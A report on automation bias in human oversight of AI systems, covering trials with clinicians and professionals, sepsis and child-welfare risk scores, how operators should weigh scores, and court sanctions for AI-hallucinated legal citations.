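The effect of each error was probably larger than 14 points, because only half of the cases contained one. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. About 30% of participants did not consult ChatGPT, according to a summary of the trial by NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so the drop among physicians who read a wrong recommendation may have been even larger.

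Physicians in the trial still accepted some wrong outputs after 20 hours of training. No untrained physicians took part, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Qazi's group has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Recruiters and bankers who mostly ignored the advice

The European Commission's research centre ran the largest of these experiments and found much weaker reliance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a loan to repay.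 The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory and fair models equally often, but they did not follow either much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by following the advice every time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, and say they did not observe automation bias. The Commission's summary, EU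 Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that people followed both models equally but leaves out how little they followed either.

Even this weak influence affected who was chosen. Professionals favoured women when working alone, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. An operator who usually ignores a model can still discriminate because of it if its advice consistently favours one group.

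### Attention goes elsewhere

There is no general rate at which people accept wrong outputs, and results vary widely even on similar tasks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier studies in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants accepted it in one study and 75% in the other.

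Most of the people who accepted the wrong output had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Only a minority of those who had opened them all accepted it. This suggests that people made the mistake mainly because they had not looked at all the evidence, and less because they decided to trust the aid over it.

Parasuraman and Manzey argue in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that people accept wrong outputs because, when they have several things to do, they take attention away from the task the automation seems to be handling. Parasuraman and two colleagues had found in 1993 that people often missed the failures of an automated engine monitor when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but caught nearly all of them when watching the monitor was their only job. The 2010 review found the same problem among both experts and beginners.

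Skitka's experiment fits this account. Steering took constant attention, and the aid appeared to be monitoring the gauges. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and some students may have reported that feeling afterwards to explain their mistakes.

Operators can look at the right evidence and still accept a wrong output. Manzey and colleagues found signs in their experiments that some people opened the right reading but didn't take it in. Others see contrary evidence and dismiss it, like the officer in Reno who looked at Jason Killinger's driving licence and suspected a conspiracy. Making evidence easier to find on screen would help people who haven't looked at it, but would do little for those who dismiss it.

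Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study of ice forming on an aircraft. Pilots followed wrong advice from an automated aid even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that it was wrong. Their performance fell further when the aid recommended what to do than when it only identified where the ice was. An output that proposes an action may therefore need more scrutiny than one that describes a situation, because the operator can follow it without working out what to do.

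### Good systems discourage checking

Divided attention explains the mammography result less well, because the radiologists rated one image at a time. But they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A record like this is a reason to trust a system, but often a weaker one than people think. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that its first 50 outputs will all be right.

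One failure can reduce this trust. In the life-support studies, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses unchecked. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected behaviour more than a run of successes did. But operators can only learn from failures they find out about. The recruiters and bankers in the Commission's study complained that nobody told them whether their choices, or the model's, had turned out well.

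Checking also costs time, and skipping it can be reasonable. A check is worth making when:

**chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of the check**

Suppose software reads the totals on invoices and gets one in 200 wrong. A check finds 80% of the errors, and each error costs £100 to fix later, so the check saves 40p per invoice on average. If it takes three minutes of a clerk's time, at £20 an hour, it costs £1. It is cheaper for the clerk to accept the totals unchecked, although researchers running an experiment would count each wrong total accepted as a commission error.

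Alberdi et al. (2009) argue for similar reasons that the term "over-reliance" can mislead. It implies that the operator's attitude is at fault, so an organisation may respond with more training or a new procedure, when the same error can have several causes that neither would fix. The invoice clerk doesn't need training, and to get fewer wrong totals the organisation has to make the check quicker or the software better.

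Rare errors are also harder to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, because people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

A more accurate model may make its reviewer less effective. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, errors get through in 2% of cases. If a better model is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer, now less alert, catches only half of its errors, they get through in 0.5% of cases. The people affected are better off, but the reviewer now corrects the model in only 0.5% of cases, down from 8%.

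These experiments are difficult to apply to daily work. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test mammograms and half of Qazi's cases, far more often than most organisations would tolerate. Operators may be less alert to errors that turn up once a month. But nobody's health depended on these experiments, and people may take more care with real patients.

### Anchors and fluent prose

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number that one has already seen. Researchers who study advice measure how far people move from their own first estimate towards it:

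**Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees 40% from a model and settles on 30% has given the model's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical method and found that the experts in their study gave the model's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own first estimate 0.55.

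A weight of about half can be rational, because averaging is usually the best way to combine two independent estimates of similar quality. But the experts also moved towards the model's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less than when it was better, which is evidence of bias. Experts with more years of practice relied on the model less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

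Half of the estimates in each round had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 reversals out of 280 both with and without it. But wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The weight experts gave the model's estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48. Some of this shift may have been sensible, because the experts' unaided estimates were also less accurate when they had to hurry. With so few reversals, the study could easily have missed a change in how often they happened.

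People may also accept a language model's mistakes because they come in confident, well-organised prose, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". This is plausible, since people often judge the quality of thinking by the quality of writing, and a model can write equally well about a right diagnosis and a wrong one. But Qazi and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would have required giving some physicians the same wrong diagnosis in clumsy notes or as a bare label. Fluent wording is not necessary for a large effect, since the radiologists in the mammography experiment were misled by a single rating with no prose.

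### Who pays for the mistake?

The invoice calculation works because the same business pays for both the check and the error. In many of the cases in this report, the error harms someone else. Checking time cards takes a detective an afternoon, but someone else may go to jail if the detective doesn't check. The detective therefore has much less reason to check than society does.

Fear of blame can also lead people to accept wrong outputs. A loan officer who overrides a score and approves a loan that fails has to explain the decision, while one who follows the score can cite it as the reason. An officer may therefore find it safer to follow the score even when they believe it is wrong.

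The Commission's study gives mixed evidence on incentives. The generic model predicted applicants' performance better than the fair one (91% accuracy against 85% in hiring), so professionals who wanted to earn more had a reason to accept its discriminatory advice. Yet they gave up most of that extra money. In later interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge its guidelines. This suggests that an employer's expectations may matter more than a small payment, though the sample of 13 volunteers is small.

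Making people answerable for their decisions does not always help. Mosier and colleagues told some of the pilots in their study that they would be held accountable, but this had no significant effect on errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

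Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that bad information misleads people whatever its source. A junior doctor who hears a wrong diagnosis from a consultant may well repeat it, but that wouldn't be called automation bias. The mammography experiment and Qazi's trial both compared wrong advice with right advice from the same apparent source, so their results could reflect either a special deference to machines or the ordinary effect of being told something false.

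To find out whether people accept wrong advice because it comes from a model, researchers would have to give everyone the same wrong advice and tell some that it came from a model and others that it came from a person. Both sources would need the same reputation for accuracy, because it is sensible to give more weight to the one that is usually right. A third group would get no advice, to show how many people make the mistake on their own. If 20% of doctors chose the wrong diagnosis on their own, 50% did so after a colleague suggested it and 55% after a model did, then bad advice of any kind would account for an increase of 30 percentage points, and the fact that it came from a model would add five more.

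Some experiments have made part of this comparison, and they tend to support the objection. In the face-matching study by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin described earlier, the "same person" labels swayed volunteers about equally whether they believed the labels came from a computer or a human. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants. Participants showed no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's.

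People may treat numerical estimates differently. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved their estimates about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study of algorithmic advice in which they moved them about 45%. A person might reasonably trust software more with a calculation than with a judgement about someone's character.

The objection is harder to apply to omission errors. When Skitka's aid failed to announce an event, it gave the students no false information, yet they missed the event far more often than students without an aid. A human lookout might have had the same effect, since people often make less effort when they share a task. In Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, adding a co-pilot did not significantly reduce either kind of error.

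If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, an organisation should worry about wrong advice from any source. A model still poses a particular risk, because a flawed one can give the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses it, whereas a mistaken consultant misleads only the doctors who ask for advice.

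## How should an operator check a score or a prediction before acting?

One reason people accept wrong outputs is that they have not looked at all the evidence. A fixed procedure can prompt operators to check the right things in a useful order:

1. Confirm that the case falls within the system's intended purpose and resembles the cases on which someone has tested it.
2. Check the data that went into the output.
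3. Find out what the number means and where the threshold lies.
4. Form a provisional judgement before looking at the output.
5. Look for independent evidence.
6. Weigh the harm that each kind of error would do.
7. Act, wait or escalate, and record why.

The deployer can complete much of the first and third steps once for each system, but the operator has to do the rest for every case.

### Has anyone tested the model on cases like this one?

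In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic hospital records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

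The model's AUC was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Epic had reported much better results, but for different patients and a different definition of sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic built the model on records from three organisations that did not include Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, whereas the Michigan researchers looked for clinical signs too.

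In later research, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A cancer centre that relied on the model's average performance at other hospitals would therefore have expected too much of it.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and the new one did better in all four. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version went on to develop sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the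 old version. The researchers still advise every hospital to test the model locally, because the results varied so much between sites. All four health systems had adjusted the new version before the comparison, so a hospital that skips this step may get worse results. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

A doctor on a ward can't run a test like this, so the deployer has to run it and tell staff the result. Otherwise staff may assume somebody has tested the system thoroughly. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes physicians who trusted a tool for outlining the colon in scans. Its developers had tested it on images from only three machines, and the physicians probably did not know how little the images varied.

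### Are the inputs right, and what does the number mean?

A well-tested model can still give a bad answer if its data are missing or wrong. Epic advises hospitals not to use the new version's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. In the four health systems, 10% to 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so the model could not give a reliable score beforehand. A nurse should not be reassured by the absence of an alert for a newly arrived patient.

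The data can also be accurate but describe the wrong situation. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of the teams' discussions of 207 reports. In one, the caseworkers suspected that the score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. The adult now living with the child was a step-parent.

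The operator then needs to know what the number measures. The Douglas County score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. But caseworkers have to decide whether the new report justifies an investigation, and the score does not take that report into account.

A score's scale can also mislead. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a similar tool in another Colorado county, where a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48%. The screen displayed these percentages, but staff seem to have discussed only the scores. In Douglas County, a caseworker said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that ..."

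The same score can also call for different responses in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new version of Epic's model, the University of Michigan would have to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. A score of 25 would then raise an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

Operators should also ask what period a prediction covers. Across the four health systems, 13% to 26% of scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis at some point in the patient's stay, but only 3% to 5% were followed by it within 12 hours. A doctor can use the higher figures to decide whom to put on a watchlist, but needs the 12-hour figures to decide whom to examine first.

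Some systems show a label without its probability. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of a bone marrow cell that a model rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be another type. If the screen shows only "plasma cell", a pathologist counting plasma cells to diagnose a blood cancer cannot see that the result was almost a tie.

### Why judge before looking?

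An operator who makes a provisional judgement before seeing the output can compare the two. If the operator writes the judgement down, others can later see whether the output changed the decision. Researchers have tested whether judging first also reduces errors.

The Douglas County teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view before opening the score. The whole process took about 12 minutes on average. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its view. When a score disagreed, the caseworkers usually found a reason to discount it, such as the weight it gave to old events. Teams changed their decision because of a high score only twice. In one case, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 they reconsidered some cuts that nobody had ruled out as signs of abuse.

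The caseworkers may often have been right to discount the score, since they knew about the new report, which was not among the model's inputs. But a team that accepts every score it agrees with and explains away nearly all the others learns little from the scores. The team could write down in advance how high or low a score would have to be for them to re-examine a case.

### From 15% to 78%

Suppose a hospital's sepsis alerts are right 15% of the time, a realistic figure given the tests of Epic's model. Out of 100 alerts, 15 are right and 85 are wrong. A doctor orders a blood test whose result the model does not use. The test is positive for 80% of patients with sepsis and 4% of those without it, so a positive result is 20 times likelier if the alert is right than if it is wrong. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio. With it, the formula from the benefits example becomes simpler:

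**Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

The odds before the test are 15 to 85, or about 0.18. Multiplying by 20 gives about 3.5, which is a 78% probability that the alert is right. Counting patients gives the same answer. The test is positive for 12 of the 15 right alerts and about 3.4 of the 85 wrong ones, and 12 out of 15.4 is 78%. A negative result would have lowered the probability to about 4%, and a check is only worth making if it could lower the probability as well as raise it.

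Now suppose the doctor skips the test and asks a colleague, "The system has flagged this patient for sepsis. Do you agree?" The colleague tends to go along with the alert, agreeing with 90% of right alerts and 85% of wrong ones, so their agreement raises the probability of sepsis only to 16%. A witness's choice from a line-up adds little after a face match for the same reason. To get a useful second opinion, the doctor should ask a colleague who hasn't been told about the alert to examine the patient.

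| What the doctor learns | How often with a right alert | How often with a wrong alert | Chance that the alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | – | – | 15% |
| An independent test is positive | 80% | 4% | 78% |
| A colleague who knows about the alert agrees | 90% | 85% | 16% |
| The patient has a fast heartbeat, which the model has already used | 95% | 90% | 16% |

### Counting the same fact twice

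The last row of the table shows an easier mistake to make, counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a fast heartbeat is five times as common among patients with sepsis as among other patients on the ward. A doctor who sees an alert and multiplies the odds by five because the patient's heart is racing would get 47%. But the model has already used the patient's heartbeat, as with the house move in the benefits example. Nearly every flagged patient has a fast heartbeat, so noticing it barely changes the probability.

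The operator therefore needs to know how common a fact is among false alerts, not among people in general. A list of the model's inputs helps. If the provider keeps that list secret, the deployer can go through 50 past false alerts and count how many involved the fact in question. If 45 did, the fact is weak evidence that the next alert is right.

Double counting can also happen when the model uses the operator's own actions as data. The first version of Epic's model used data on whether a patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. A doctor who orders antibiotics and then sees the score rise may take this as confirmation, when the score partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers who studied the model,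 suspects it relied on several kinds of data that reflect doctors' suspicions.

Kamran and colleagues measured the effect on 77,582 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they included only predictions made before clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment. About 5% of the patients flagged at that stage had sepsis, a similar share to that among all patients. The earlier predictions were also based on less data, which could explain part of the fall. Epic's second version did much better in a similar comparison, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 in the four health systems.

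In Douglas County, the score was based mostly on the family history that caseworkers had just read. If a team was already worried about that history, a high score added little. It would have added more if the team's concern had come from the new report, which the model had not used.

### What would each mistake cost?

A probability alone doesn't tell an operator what to do. If *F* is the harm done by acting on a wrong flag and *M* is the harm done by ignoring a right one, acting is better than not acting when the chance that the flag is right exceeds:

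**Break-even probability = F / (F + M)**

Suppose that ignoring a septic patient is nine times as bad as examining a patient without sepsis. The break-even probability is then 10%, so an alert that is right 15% of the time justifies the examination. Giving a treatment with serious side effects to a patient without sepsis might be as bad as leaving a septic patient untreated. The break-even probability would then be 50%, and the doctor would need the positive test as well as the alert. Falsely accusing somebody of fraud might be nine times as bad as ignoring a correct flag. The break-even probability would then be 90%, so even 78% would not be enough.

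Operators will rarely have exact numbers for these harms, but a rough ratio is often enough to tell whether a flag justifies drastic action or only a closer look. The ratio should include harm to the person affected as well as to the organisation.

Waiting makes sense if better evidence is coming and a delay would do little harm. Sepsis may not allow much time. At Emory, patients correctly flagged by the new version of Epic's model met the criteria for sepsis a median of 1.9 hours later. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but a second high score based on nearly the same data is not additional evidence.

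An operator should escalate a case if the evidence conflicts and a mistake would be serious, or if the right action is beyond their authority. The operator should record their provisional judgement, the model's output, the evidence on both sides and its sources, and the reason for the decision. A reviewer can then see whether the operator found anything that the model had not already used.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

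A fault in a child protection tool gave researchers a rare chance to see whether trained staff follow wrong scores in real cases. Since August 2016, staff who screen calls to the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The score summarises the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or that someone will report the child again. If the risk of removal is high enough, the system marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

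For some time after the launch, the software that fetched the data wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, such as records of a family's past contact with the agency. Many scores were still correct or close, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the staff had seen and what the staff had done.

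Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% when it was not. They still took the tool into account. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, compared with 71% afterwards.

Investigators' findings also supported the staff's choices. Among families in that same range of scores, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators never see the score, according to Allegheny County (2024), so it could not have influenced their findings.

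The staff were worse at discounting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the system wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases it marked that way. At lower scores, they showed no clear sign of discounting overestimates. This may be because a call or an old record can give a clear reason to worry, but few facts can show that a child is safe.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the staff did as well as they did. The staff had heard about the allegation, which the model did not use. They could look up the family's records, so they saw the correct history even when the model had received a zero. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. The researchers ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, but they cannot tell from this study.

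The staff do not appear to have discovered the fault. They probably judged many cases from the call and the records, and their answers differed from the score because the score was wrong. An operator can correct an error without knowing about it, as long as they have other evidence and use it.

### Do these tools help children?

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. It covered 4,681 children, and teams could see a risk score for about half of the families. In the group with scores, 29% fewer children later went to hospital with injuries than in the group without, a difference of six percentage points. The teams did not investigate more families overall, but they made better choices about which ones to investigate.

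The teams' notes suggest this happened because, with a score summarising the family's history, they paid more attention to things the model left out or did not make clear, such as the new allegation and which adult had custody. They also knew what the model left out. Their training included the example of a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whose case they had to send for investigation whatever the score. The hospital results cover only the first year of the trial, a restriction the researchers had not planned, but the full sample gave similar results.

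*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports another randomised trial, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors with access to a score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and the agency later received fewer reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Because of a technical limitation, teams in a large western county could see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study the score's effect across about 130,000 observations. Teams investigated fewer low-risk reports when they could see the score, but the effect was small and faded over time. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool in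 the Colorado trial, so she had no obvious reason to play down the benefits.

The Colorado results may differ partly because the teams saw the score at different times. Teams in Grimon and Mills's study saw it after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, while those in Douglas County saw it after they had reached a view. The counties and the studies also differed in other ways, so this is only a possibility.

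### When the operator cannot check

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish a diagnosis, which concerns something already true, from a forecast, which concerns something that hasn't happened yet. A person can see that a model has labelled a photograph of a dog as a cat, but can't tell by looking at a family whether the authorities will remove a child within two years. People also tend to be worse than statistical models at forecasts like this. The Allegheny staff could check what went into the forecast and consider facts it left out, but they could not check the forecast itself.

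Some operators cannot do even that. They may see only a score and have no way to get other information about the person, or they may have only 12 seconds for each case, like the recruiter described earlier. They may also never find out how often they were wrong. For example, once the authorities have removed a child from home, nobody can observe what would have happened if the child had stayed.

In these situations, a rule should not count the operator's approval as a safeguard. It should require the deployer to test the model on the deployer's own cases before relying on it, and to keep comparing predictions with outcomes where possible. Without other evidence, the output should lead only to actions that do little harm if it is wrong, such as offering a family help or moving a file up a queue. Before anyone refuses a benefit or removes a child from home, the rule should require independent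 evidence strong enough to justify the action by itself. If no such evidence can exist, the rule should forbid using the output for that decision. The person affected should also be able to appeal to someone with the time and authority to gather new facts.

Medicine is again an exception. A doctor cannot check whether a particular patient will have a heart attack in the next ten years, but it can still be sensible to prescribe a cheap and fairly safe drug based on a well-tested risk score. This is justified because the score has proved accurate for similar patients, and because this patient knows the odds and can refuse. A rule for such cases should therefore require good testing and informed consent, and should not describe the prediction as verified by the doctor.

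## How should generated text, code and proposed actions be checked?

Generated text is easier to check than a score in one respect, because a reader can often compare its claims with a source. A lawyer can read the judgment to check a chatbot's statement that a court reduced somebody's sentence in 2013, while a doctor has no way to check a ten-year forecast for one patient. But checking text takes more work, because one page may contain 30 separate claims, and finding that 29 are correct is little evidence that the thirtieth is.

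The operator therefore has to check whether each claim's source exists, whether the source supports the claim, and whether it is still current. They also have to check the text as a whole for omissions.

Court filings are the best place to see these checks fail. Language models sometimes make up plausible statements or sources, called hallucinations. An opponent in court has a motive to look for them, and the judge may publish the result, whereas a hallucination in a private memo may never be discovered.

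### Four checks on a citation

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer for a company called Affable Avenue, filed a brief in a trademark case in New York. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist. A later filing cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast" under the volume and page number of an unrelated criminal appeal. Feldman sent the judge a screenshot of search results to prove that the case was real. The screenshot showed a case with nearly the same name but a different number, and the law he was arguing about does not appear in that case.

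The name, court, date and reference number of a cited case must therefore all lead to the same document. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* separates a real reference number attached to the wrong name from a case that cannot be found anywhere, because the two errors need different checks.

The next check is whether the source supports the claim. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer's brief stated that the court had reversed longer sentences "on similar facts" in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*. That case is real, but the court had upheld the longer sentence. The brief also quoted words that do not appear in the judgment. The lawyer, Steven Howe, had asked a staff member to write a first draft with CoCounsel, a commercial AI tool for lawyers. He then worked on the draft himself for six hours,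 but a person can edit a draft without opening any of its sources.

Errors like Howe's are common. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 AI errors in court documents. LawDistrict classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations. Checking only that each case exists would miss nearly half of these errors.

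A source can also be real and accurately quoted but out of date. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a database that records whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. Other fields have the same problem, for example when a medical society withdraws a guideline.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find because there is no citation to look up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client could have contested, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief could be correct. To find an omission, the operator has to start from the source and look for its important points in the generated text. Before reading a summary of a patient's record, a doctor might write down "allergies, current drugs, reason for admission" and then look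 for each. But this catches only missing items that the doctor thought to list. A complete check requires reading the whole record, so the summary then saves little time.

| Check | Example of a failure | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A case that no court decided | Look up the name and number together |
| Does it support the claim? | A real case with the opposite result | Read the relevant passage |
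| Is it current? | A decision that a higher court has overturned | Use a citator or find the latest version |
| What is missing? | A strong argument that the draft dropped | Start from the source, or ask someone who knows the case |

### From *Mata* to *Flycatcher*

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six invented judgments, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the judgments, the claimant's lawyers filed what appeared to be copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake judgment.

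Judge Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his own, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A search for that case's name can now turn up a genuine court document containing the fake text, which is another reason to open a search result and read it.

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court in New York said that lawyers must, at a minimum, "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. The court based this on Rule 11, which has long required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided the existing rules were enough.

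The Fifth Circuit applied those rules in February 2026 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 made-up quotations and five other serious misstatements in a brief by Heather Hersh, though the cases she cited were real. Hersh blamed summaries on public legal websites, so the court read the summaries of those cases and found none of the false quotations there. It fined her $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lower if she had been more forthcoming. Elrod wrote that hallucinations are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, and that these are harder to recognise than fake cases.

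In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided the following month, the lawyer said she had not used AI. Her brief cited two cases that did not exist and included a false quotation. She thought she had copied the passage from an older brief, which she could no longer find. The Seventh Circuit only admonished her. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) explains that the errors were unintentional, that she was contrite, and that the passage concerned a legal standard nobody disputed.

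If her account is right, *Dec* shows how a hallucination can reach people who never chose to use a model. In 2026, a British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A rule that covers only text the operator knows to be generated would miss both incidents. The duty in *Park* covers them because it applies to every source.

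The Seventh Circuit also criticised the opposing lawyers in *Dec* for failing to notice the errors, though less severely. Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, compare this with a California dispute in which one lawyer cited fake cases in a letter to another. The second lawyer drafted a court order relying on them and the judge approved it, though all three had a chance to look up the cases. When the second lawyer's client appealed, the appeal court agreed that the order was wrong but held that the client had lost the right to complain.

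*Flycatcher* had the harshest result. Feldman filed false citations in three separate documents, two of them after the judge had questioned the first. He said he had run the original brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so the company lost without a decision on its arguments. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the company could sue Feldman for malpractice. In October the judge also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who reported the fake citations. National Law Review (2026) points out that such awards give lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' work.

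Penalties vary widely. The Seventh Circuit followed *Dec* with a $5,000 sanction in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, according to Sawicki's *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (2026). Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that about half the cases cited in the brief were fake or wrongly labelled as the court's own. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes an Alabama lawyer who had to pay more than $55,000 in fees. Honesty and repetition seem to matter at least as much as the number of errors. Howe admitted his mistake at once, but the Sixth Circuit still refused to pay him, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to officials who could discipline him. His client's appeal had to start again with new briefs.

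### 2,334 cases and counting

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps the best-known record of these cases. His database listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI (2026). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by late November.

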